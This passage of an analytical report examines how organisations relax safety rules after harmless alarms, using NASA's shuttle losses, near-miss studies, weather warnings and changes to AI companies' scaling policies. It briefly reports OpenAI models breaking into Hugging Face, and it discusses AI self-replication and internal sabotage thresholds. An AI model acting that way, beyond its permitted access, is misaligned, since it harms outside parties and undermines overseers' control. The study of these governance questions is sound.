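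Unlike the residents of South Carolina, who had the Weather Channel, governments, customers and rival companies have no independent source of information about AI alarms. Outside reviewers such as METR help, but they depend on the access that companies give them. In the tornado interviews, people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, whatever the actual ratio was. Outsiders' views of AI alarms may similarly depend more on whether they trust the company than on its record. This is a problem for companies that benefit when people think their models are powerful, because sceptics may see an alarm as advertising.

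Outsiders also rarely learn how an alarm ended. People can see a hurricane turn away, but an AI company may announce that it cannot rule out a danger and never publish a firm answer. People may then count every quiet month as proof that the alarm was false. Publishing the results of follow-up tests would give them better evidence, especially if the company explains whether the model lacked the ability or safeguards were holding the danger back.

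When a company should raise an alarm depends partly on how much a false one reduces later responses. Suppose 60% of outsiders would act on a company's next alarm, and three of its first four alarms have been false. A fifth false alarm would raise the share of false alarms from 75% to 80%. If people reacted as strongly as Trainor and colleagues' result implies, about 58% would act next time. If one real danger is still to come and the loss is again 100 times the cost of acting, counting the lost trust would raise the minimum probability of danger at which acting makes sense from 1% to about 3.3%. If Lim and colleagues are right, it would stay at 1%. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, so a company that cites lost trust as a reason for fewer alarms is relying on the higher of two disputed estimates from a different field.

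Stating a probability is easier than issuing fewer alarms, and it has better experimental support. If a company says only that it "cannot rule out" danger, people who take that to mean danger is likely may feel misled when nothing happens. But a probability given without explanation could backfire, because AI alarms may concern probabilities well below the 17% to 23% at which LeClerc's students took too few precautions. A company that announced only a 3% chance of a dangerous ability might lead people to ignore the alarm. It would do better to also explain why it is acting, for example by saying that the possible harm is large enough to justify safeguards at any probability above 1%.

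## Why do organisations relax safeguards after repeated escapes from harm?

Outsiders may stop believing a company's alarms, but the company can also weaken its own safety rule. This is erosion if the company does it because of cost or pressure, without evidence that the danger is lower. Two well-documented cases come from NASA, which lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts after years of accepting damage that its designs were supposed to prevent.

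### O-rings before Challenger

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup. The designers expected hot gas would never touch the rings. But in a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Thiokol doubted the opening would cause significant problems.

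The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident follows what happened next, flight by flight.

| Flight | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring | No mention at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Damage in two joints | Acceptable up to a calculated limit of 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | Coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C); gas got past the first ring in two joints between segments | "not desirable but is acceptable" |
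| April 1985 | A ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; the backup ring was damaged too | A formal bar on launching, which the booster manager waived for six flights in a row |
| January 1986 | A joint failed at 31°F (−1°C), destroying Challenger and killing its crew of seven | |

The original standard allowed no damage to the rings. The crucial change came in 1984, when Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Although this margin was only about 5%, NASA's problem report concluded that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches", and damage below the limit now counted as confirmation of the analysis.

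The limit assumed that the first ring would seal, but in April 1985 one didn't. This should have cast doubt on the calculation for every joint, as Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager. Mulloy testified that the bar on launching had required him to check whether the latest damage was "within our experience base", which grew to include each damaged flight that returned safely.

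NASA blamed the April failure on a leak test whose pressure was too low to reveal a bad ring, so it raised the pressure. But higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty that protected the rings. As the test pressure for nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle-ring problems rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

Officials also claimed a safety factor of three, because gas had eroded a ring to only a third of the depth at which rings failed in tests. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman rejected this use of the term. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

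### Foam before Columbia

Insulating foam covered the space shuttle's external fuel tank, and NASA's specification did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and NASA had to replace more than 300 of them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how NASA came to treat foam strikes on the shuttle as a maintenance issue. In 1983, a piece of foam measuring 19 by 12 inches broke off a ramp near the front of the shuttle's external tank. NASA logged an "in-flight anomaly", which staff had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. They closed it after repairing the tiles, without recording any fix for the cause of the foam loss.

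By 1993 managers were closing foam anomalies partly because the losses were "in-family", meaning NASA had seen and analysed the problem before. Even performance outside the limits could count as in-family if it had happened before and the programme approved it. NASA had introduced the category after Challenger to direct attention to unfamiliar problems, but it also reduced attention to familiar ones.

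In October 2002 a large chunk of foam from the same ramp hit one of the boosters. This time managers did not log it as an anomaly. They set a deadline for an explanation that fell after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

A slide at the next readiness review stated that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. Only three of those flights were known to have lost foam from the ramp, so the other 109 gave little evidence of the damage such a piece could do. By the same arithmetic that applies to harmless alarms, three escapes are compatible with a risk of dangerous damage of up to 63% each time the ramp loses foam. The slide also wrongly stated that the ramp's design had not changed. On 16 January 2003 foam from the ramp struck Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

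The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who published a study of the Challenger launch in 1996, calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually redefine a departure from the expected as normal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares NASA's experience base to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations.

People still disagree about whether NASA knew it was gambling. Feynman compared the launches to Russian roulette, and the presidential commission concluded that NASA accepted growing risk apparently because it had got away with it before. The Columbia board replied that the gamble is clear only in hindsight, because NASA's managers thought each launch decision was correct, whereas someone playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may kill. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that makes this argument, according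 to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so it does not independently support her view. If she is right, though, a rule against knowingly taking large risks would not have stopped the managers.

### Experiments with near misses

Deadlines, budgets and staff all changed during the shuttle programme, so its history cannot isolate the effect of an escape. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) ran experiments to isolate that effect in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure.

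In one study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Their ratings were similar for the near miss and the success, but significantly different for the failure. Few people would learn from a near miss if their organisation rewarded it as a success.

In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same failure data for a risky choice, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these people felt safer without having lowered their estimate of the statistical probability of failure. They had considered whether people were lowering that estimate, which could be partly sensible because an escape is some evidence of safety.

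The effect also appeared outside spaceflight. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people told about near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance.

How people interpret the escape can reverse the effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. It may also help explain why South Carolina's residents stayed willing to evacuate, since both hurricanes had visibly struck nearby.

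In 1988, debris knocked a tile off the space shuttle Atlantis, exposing its skin to the heat of re-entry. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander later told the Columbia accident board that the heat might otherwise have burned through. NASA could have concluded from the flight either that a shuttle can survive losing a tile or that Atlantis survived because of where the missing tile was.

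These were mostly hypothetical choices by individuals, so they cannot show how much near misses contributed to years of decisions by NASA's committees. But they do suggest that after a benign alarm, a company could take the easy precaution of recording what would have happened if one more safeguard had failed.

### Costs, proof and memory

An organisation can relax a safeguard even if nobody misreads an escape, because the drawbacks of keeping it are easier to see than the benefits. After the October 2002 foam strike, delaying the next flight beyond early December would have kept the crew of the International Space Station in orbit past its 180-day limit and made NASA miss a major construction date. Managers knew when both would happen. Nobody could tell which later flight the delay would save, and if it had saved Columbia, nobody would have known.

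The burden of proof also shifted on the night before the Challenger launch, when Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for a temperature of at least 53°F. Engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but managers now asked them to show that it was unsafe. In bench tests at 50°F, a squeezed O-ring had failed to regain contact with the metal within ten minutes. But the engineers had no tests of how cold affected the damage from hot gas, and Thiokol's managers overruled them.

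The managers compared only flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern between 53°F and 75°F. Including the flights without damage would have made the effect of temperature obvious. All four flights at 63°F or below had ring damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

Similarly, during Columbia's last flight, engineers wanted photographs of the wing, and managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", although only the photographs could have shown how bad the damage was. In both cases NASA had not paid for better tests because it considered the problem minor, and the lack of test results then made it harder to argue for caution. The "cannot rule out" standard for AI models would weaken in the same way if staff who wanted to delay a release first had to prove that the model was dangerous.

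Organisations also forget why a rule exists. In 1988 mission control asked the crew of the shuttle Atlantis to inspect it for damage during the flight. Fourteen years later, managers declined to arrange an inspection of Columbia, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered a failure of institutional memory. The board blamed such failures partly on moving and replacing staff and records, and also described a decade of workforce cuts.

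Turnover probably doesn't explain everything, because information disappeared even when the people who had it were still there. In February 1985 an 18-page briefing warned that cold made gas more likely to get past the rings. By the time top managers met later that month, the briefing had been cut to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

### Were the relaxations wrong, or only unlucky?

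A collection of disasters contains the relaxed safeguards that ended badly and leaves out the rest. People study NASA's decisions to accept shuttle anomalies because two shuttles were lost, but NASA expected many anomalies on every mission and must have accepted a large number that never hurt anyone. Relaxing a precaution can also be right, as when testing before the year 2000 showed that far fewer chips would fail than experts had feared.

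Feynman also examined the shuttle's main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. The original certification rule required two sample engines to have run without failure for twice the certified time. After finding cracks in turbine blades, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. It then argued that a cracked blade was not a failure unless it broke completely. Feynman thought this was the same decline in standards as with the O-rings, but he conceded that the cracks might be only a maintenance problem. A decline in standards therefore does not prove that an accident is coming.

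To answer the objection properly, researchers would need to sample relaxations without knowing how they turned out. They could take every waiver from a programme over several years and ask engineers to judge, using only documents from the time, whether new evidence about the hazard supported it. They would then compare how often accidents followed the supported and unsupported waivers, counting near misses and failed parts too because accidents are rare. If waivers based only on a safe record did no worse than waivers based on tests, the case against NASA's reasoning would be much weaker.

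The near-miss experiments avoid this selection problem, though their stakes were low. Warnings written before an accident also help, because they don't depend on hindsight. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote that a joint failure could cause "loss of human life" and asked for a dedicated team to fix the problem. The Columbia board found no comparable record of growing concern about foam, so hindsight is a bigger worry in that case.

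### Signs of erosion before an accident

Erosion often leaves traces in an organisation's documents, which staff or auditors can check while there is still time:

- **Staff compare each result with the last one they accepted** and no longer with the original requirement. An AI company might argue that a new model is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, without asking how close it is to the threshold.
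- **The limit moves to fit the latest result**, as it did for the turbine blades.
- **The same exception keeps recurring**, or the deadline for resolving a problem moves past the event it was supposed to precede.
- **Someone closes a problem that nobody has fixed.** In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer requested closure of the O-ring problem while his own team was still looking for a solution. When the commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it."
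- **The case for continuing relies on a safe record** and includes no new test of the danger.
- **Warnings become shorter or milder** on their way to the people who make the decision.

A justified recalibration can produce some of these signs, since it may also move a limit or close a long-running problem. The best check is to ask which new finding about the danger supports the change, and whether the organisation would have tightened the rule if that finding had shown greater danger.

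## Have AI companies loosened their commitments as models neared the thresholds?

Anthropic has more than once dropped or narrowed several of its most demanding commitments when a model was close to triggering them, though it often added other rules at the same time. Its stated reasons were mostly ambiguous tests, cost and competition, and never that earlier alarms had proved harmless. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also loosened some rules and tightened others.

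The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the main changes in most versions and usually gives a reason. The table adds details from the policy texts.

| Version | Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Autonomous replication becomes a "checkpoint" | Looser | That level of ability does not need ASL-3 safeguards |
| 2.0 | Sixfold safety buffer dropped | Looser | The science is too immature to set a precise figure |
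| 2.0 | Anthropic must show that a model is well below each threshold; new AI research threshold | Tighter | Fixed tests may miss dangers or be too cautious |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
| 2.1 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tighter | To clarify when stronger safeguards apply |
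| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer insiders | Looser | Insiders matter little to the dangers in question |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Unilateral pause commitment replaced | Looser | Ambiguity, politics, and the cost of acting alone |
| 3.0 | Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals | Tighter | More openness about risk |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI research threshold reworded | Unclear | To express the original intent |
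| 3.2, April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews | Tighter | None given |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold reworded | Mixed | To track the feared danger better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold reworded again | Mixed | The threshold is hard to define |

Version 3.4 was still the current policy in mid-November 2026.

### The 2024 rewrite

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model capable of autonomous replication, roughly the ability to copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on safeguards, but would no longer have to apply them automatically.

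Anthropic explained that it had set the original level as a stopgap while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3. This is the right kind of argument for a recalibration, because it concerns how dangerous the abilities are. But the changelog contains no test results or threat analysis to support it, and no scores that would help check critics' claim that models had already reached the original level.

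Before the rewrite, Anthropic had already replaced the autonomy tests that the policy named, according to the company's review of its first year under the policy. On one reading, it should have amended the policy first. It thought the new tests better measured whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

Anthropic admits in the same review that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, so it was already falling short of the rule when it dropped the rule. It judged the risk to be minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, and it was open about the lapse. Still, a company that cannot measure its safety buffer could widen the buffer instead of dropping the rule.

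Although the rewrite reduced the consequences of the autonomy alarm, it made the weapons alarm more likely to go off. It replaced tests specified in advance with the "cannot rule out" standard that later led Anthropic to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary, describes a less obvious loosening. The policy's focus narrowed from containment, which includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, to security against thieves. The commentary adds that this made little difference at ASL-3.

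### The weeks before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic originally promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise in an update on 31 March 2025, 52 days before the promise would have come due with the release of Opus 4 under ASL-3. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The update partly made up for the dropped promise by defining a higher weapons threshold and splitting the AI research threshold into two levels, with more detail on the safeguards for each.

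Anthropic changed the security standard even closer to the deadline. ASL-3 was supposed to protect a model's weights from most thieves, and until May 2025 the only ones it didn't have to cover were highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic also stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders acting on their own and any other insiders a state had compromised.

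Its argument is somewhat persuasive. The weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, and a jailbreak that works on every question is more likely to lead to that than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights. The main worry behind the AI research threshold was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which does not usually depend on theft.

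But Anthropic could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard, and in May 2025 it cited no new finding about insiders. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025 and led the next big rewrite, has since said it was unrealistic to secure the weights against technically sophisticated staff with authorised access in the time available. This suggests that the deadline also influenced the decision, even if the argument about insiders was sincere.

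### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (24 February 2026) removed that commitment.

GovAI lists several other losses. Anthropic no longer commits to security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing its model weights, and instead recommends it for the whole industry. The new policy describes safeguards one capability level ahead instead of two. Anthropic also removed references to nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and cyber operations without explanation. However, it kept all its existing safeguards and promised a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor has, if it could do so at similar cost.

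Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- **The thresholds were much more ambiguous than expected.** That left Anthropic with only a weak case for asking others to act.
- **The political climate had changed.** Governments were putting competitiveness and economic growth first, and safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States.
- **The higher levels were too hard to reach alone.** Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

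Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily. It rejected this option because doing so would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic also argued that the world could become less safe if one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards. The least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", but it expected the problem and was preparing for it.

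Karnofsky defended the change on somewhat different grounds, including that the old policy gave Anthropic a bad incentive, as GovAI explains. If admitting that a model had reached a threshold might mean halting development, staff had a reason to conclude that it had not. A Risk Report without such consequences should be easier to write honestly. This is plausible, but it also implies that the old alarm was least trustworthy when a warning could have halted development, which gives little reason to trust Anthropic's judgement about when to stop.

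Karnofsky also thinks companies know too little about the future to choose binding rules well, so a rule that looks sensible today may later force a company to spend effort on the wrong protection. He expected that if Anthropic paused while its evidence was still ambiguous, most people would see it as crying wolf. This prediction is about the reaction to one dramatic alarm and does not rely on any record of false alarms.

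Two GovAI analysts at first disliked Anthropic's change to its pause commitment, but later agreed with much of it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, but fall behind its competitors. It could keep the commitment and use an existing exception for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

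They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public commitment to pause would have hurt the company's reputation more than publishing a report that admits high risk while defending the release. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. Both concerns seem justified whether or not Anthropic acted in good faith.

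### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend its policy, so in a narrow sense it broke no rule. Critics reply that its staff had encouraged people to rely on the commitment. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. When someone complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger has since maintained that he was describing what the conditions were, not saying that they would never change.

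Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, which he considers obviously unworkable, but should still answer for having made the promise. thezvi takes a similar view and gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the commitment. But public anger at a broken promise was the only thing enforcing the commitment, so a company that treats that anger as another reason to avoid promises also removes the enforcement, which on this view leaves only statements of intent.

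Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, concedes much of this. Thomas thinks the company and many of its staff, including Thomas, showed poor judgement in making the early commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. Thomas also recalls that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. The rewrite was therefore not a sudden response to the models of February 2026, but Anthropic also presented the old commitment to the public for a year after staff had begun to discuss replacing it.

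Chris Painter of METR worried that without a fixed line that can halt development, danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

### Moving the thresholds in 2026

The February rewrite also removed the entry-level research threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it. Version 3.0 kept only a higher threshold, at which a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The new Risk Reports extend the duty to explain to all of Anthropic's public models, but they contain only some of the explanation that crossing the old threshold would have required.

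In April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. If AI doubled only the pace of work on algorithms, and computing power still tripled, the gain would be 27-fold (3 × 9), or one and a half years' progress. Anyone who had taken the February text to be about productivity would therefore see the April version as a higher bar, although Anthropic says it had always meant this.

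The July version narrowed the threshold by excluding cases where AI only keeps progress at its old pace. If progress would have slowed to half that pace without AI, then AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. Anthropic does not count this doubling, because the trend is steady and the threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing progress. The exclusion fits that purpose, but it also means that AI could be doing a great deal of the company's research without crossing the threshold.

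In another way, the threshold became easier to meet. By July, Anthropic could declare it met if the company merely expected the doubling and it was plausible that automation was largely responsible.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the rewording, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports METR's calculation that Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had not seen the private report, but concluded from METR's public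 assessment and the text of Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The broader wording about expectations therefore allowed Anthropic to raise the alarm before any single model had clearly met the threshold. If the July narrowing delayed the alarm at all, it did so by about four months. Zinner notes that outsiders cannot check the decision because Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts.

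The change to the novel-weapons threshold is harder to judge because Anthropic raised the level of ability required but lowered the level of harm. In February the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. From May, a model had to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon only had to be about as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups, but placed it below the revised threshold. Whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the February threshold depends on how destructive the weapons would have been.

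### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a danger alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, leaving it to OpenAI's rules for how models behave and its limits on political uses of its products. Neither makes a model's release depend on how persuasive it is. The new version also allowed OpenAI to relax safeguards in response to a less careful competitor. But it introduced reports in which staff must explain why the safeguards for a dangerous model are good enough.

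OpenAI announced another revision of its framework in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, but the April 2025 version is still the latest. The break-in exposed a gap in the rules for models still in development, which is a reason to tighten them.

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework since the first version in May 2024. Version 2, in February 2025, recommended a level of security for each critical capability and addressed models that might deceive their developers. Version 3, that September, added harmful manipulation, a danger similar to one OpenAI had dropped five months earlier. Version 2 also warned that Google DeepMind might adopt some protections only if other companies did too, a year before Anthropic took a similar position.

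### Learning, pressure or futility?

Anthropic says it made many of the changes to its commitments because of what it learned, and this is clearly true of some. It found that testing every three months was rushed and produced worse tests, and that fixed lists of safeguards went out of date. It also tightened some rules. But most of what it learned was about how hard its commitments were to keep. None of the loosening changes in the changelog rests on a test or trial showing that a feared ability is less dangerous than the company had thought. The closest are the arguments about autonomous replication and insiders, which are judgements without published data.

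The timing suggests that Anthropic loosened its commitments under pressure. It dropped the promise about the next level's tests weeks before it fell due, excluded more insiders days before the standard took effect, and removed the entry-level research threshold just as it became hard to stay below. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company naturally re-examines a rule when it is about to apply, and some ambiguities only become visible then. Stronger evidence is that most of the additions were reports, reviews and goals, while the largest loss was a commitment that could have stopped a model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in a remark quoted by thezvi that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

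Anthropic would call that last point **futility**, meaning that stopping alone would badly hurt the company and protect nobody. This explains why it promised to delay in some cases where it has a clear lead or where competitors are equally careful. It doesn't explain everything, because security that no company can achieve is impossible, not just pointless to achieve alone. GovAI adds that a company that believes only collective action will work should campaign hard for regulation, and that Anthropic seemed to do less of this than its own reasoning called for.

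In November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported. This supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can still stop without having promised to. It also further complicates the futility argument, because it suggests that Anthropic did not think acting alone was always useless. In the spring, thezvi had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at serious cost. It is too early to say whether this pause qualifies, and it applies only to releases, not development.

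All three explanations probably played a part. But the change in version 3.0 fits the definition of erosion, because Anthropic weakened a commitment and cited cost and competition without arguing that the danger had fallen. The change may still have been the best choice available, since a commitment the company would not have kept was giving outsiders false reassurance.

### Were harmless alarms ever the reason?

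In its published explanations, Anthropic has not cited past false alarms as a reason for loosening its commitments. In 2024 it worried that fixed tests might be "overly conservative", but it was concerned about how future tests might perform, not about a record of false alarms. In 2026 it complained that an alarm could remain ambiguous for months. That is related, since an unresolved alarm doesn't persuade anyone, but Anthropic did not argue that the absence of an attack showed its models to be safe.

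This is only weak evidence that companies can resist the argument. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it had applied ASL-3 as a precaution for one threshold and for less than a year, so it had no long record of harmless alarms to cite. Companies may also be influenced by such a record without mentioning it.

thezvi expects the argument to win eventually. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the blogger predicts that the company will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. The prediction also runs in the other direction: if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the line, the company will act as if it had crossed. The AI research alarm of November 2026 is a good opportunity to check. If Anthropic raises that threshold after a quiet year, its changelog should show whether it had any new evidence about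 the danger.

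## When should a threshold be raised, and when should the response change instead?

A company with too many false alarms can improve its test, raise its threshold, or make its response less burdensome. A better test reduces false alarms without missing more real dangers. A less burdensome response leaves every alarm in place but reduces the work each one creates. Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms and is the easiest change, since it takes only a new number, but it is the only one of the three that by design misses more real dangers.

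### The three repairs in numbers

Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 18 of them along with 98 of the safe models. Suppose also that acting on an alarm imposes a burden of 1 unit and prevents all the harm the flagged model would do, while each dangerous model the test misses does either 100 or 10 units of harm.

| Repair | Dangerous models caught | Missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
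|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 2 | 98 | 316 | 136 |
| Better test | 18 | 2 | 20 | 238 | 58 |
| Higher threshold | 14 | 6 | 20 | 634 | 94 |
| Response at half the cost | 18 | 2 | 98 | 258 | 78 |

The figures for a higher threshold assume that the scores of safe and dangerous models form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

Raising the threshold lets four additional dangerous models through, which doubles the total loss if each miss causes 100 units of loss but reduces it if each miss causes 10. The total stays the same when a miss causes about 20 times as much loss as acting on an alarm. Catastrophic dangers are probably well above that ratio in most cases, though perhaps not when acting means giving up a very valuable product for a long time.

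The better test has the lowest cost in both columns, but there may be no known way to build one yet. The cheaper response comes close if it protects almost as well as the full one. When a miss costs 100 units, half-price safeguards lose their entire saving if they let through just over 3% of the harm that the full safeguards would have prevented. A company that replaces a strong safeguard with a cheaper one therefore needs good evidence that the two are nearly equivalent.

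### How American forecasters made all three repairs

Tornado warnings improved greatly before anyone tried to reduce false alarms by warning less. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) examined 31 years of records. Between 1986 and the early 2000s, the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about before touchdown rose from roughly 25% to nearly 70%, while the false alarm ratio slowly fell. A new radar network was probably the main reason for the gains of the early 1990s. Forecasters also became more willing to issue warnings later that decade, so better equipment does not explain the whole rise.

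In October 2007 the National Weather Service stopped issuing tornado warnings for whole counties and began to draw each warning around the storm's path. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimated that this would shrink the warned area by 70% to 75% and, after allowing for people who ignore warnings, save 66 million hours of sheltering a year, worth $750 million. Forecasters gave advance warning of tornadoes about as often as before, for 68% of them in 2007 and between 61% and 70% in each of the next four years, and the average notice hardly changed.

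The third change went much less well. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that devastated Joplin, critics called for fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia infer from the records that forecasters then began requiring more evidence before issuing a warning. The share of tornadoes with advance warning fell from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–2016. The share with no warning at all, even after touchdown, rose from 21% in 2011 to 36% in 2016. Advance warnings gave 15.6 minutes' notice on average, down from 18.8 minutes before 2012.

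Forecasters' ability to tell tornadoes from other storms had not changed, and they had fewer false alarms only because they accepted more misses. The study's model implies that when about three-quarters of warnings are false, reducing the false alarm ratio by one percentage point also lowers the detection rate by about two points.

Two comparisons support this explanation. The tornadoes before and after 2012 were similar in strength and duration, so the later ones were probably not much harder to forecast. And warnings for severe thunderstorms, where nobody was pressing for fewer false alarms, changed little or not at all in 2012. However, at about the same time, forecasters also shortened the usual warning from 45 minutes to 30, which would reduce both the share of tornadoes with a warning and the advance notice people got, so the higher threshold caused only part of the decline.

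The trade may still have been acceptable, because most of the additional tornadoes missed were weak, and earlier research suggests that giving more than 15 minutes' notice saves few extra lives. But Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated the harm from each kind of error, so nobody could say whether the fall in false alarms was worth the extra misses.

Forecasters could also avoid choosing one threshold for everybody. The weather service has been planning to issue tornado warnings as probabilities, which would let a hospital start moving patients at a lower risk than would send a household to the basement. *Lives Saved vs Time Lost* (2023) estimates that such warnings would reduce both expected deaths and the cost of time spent sheltering. This is a projection, but it fits the salting experiment, in which people made better decisions when they saw the probability.

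### Quieter hospital monitors

Boston Medical Center reduced its heart monitor alarms much more sharply than forecasters reduced theirs. ECRI Institute, a patient safety organisation, reports that a pilot on one cardiology floor cut heart rate and rhythm alarms by 89%. When the hospital extended the changes to all 310 monitored beds outside intensive care, alarms from their monitors fell by 60%.

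Much of the reduction came from asking which alarms required action. Staff collected data on every type of alarm, watched how nurses responded, and turned off the sound for clinically insignificant alarms. They also replaced the electrodes on patients' skin every day, which improves the test itself by giving the monitor a cleaner signal. Nurses could now adjust an individual patient's limits as soon as a second nurse agreed, instead of waiting for a doctor's order.

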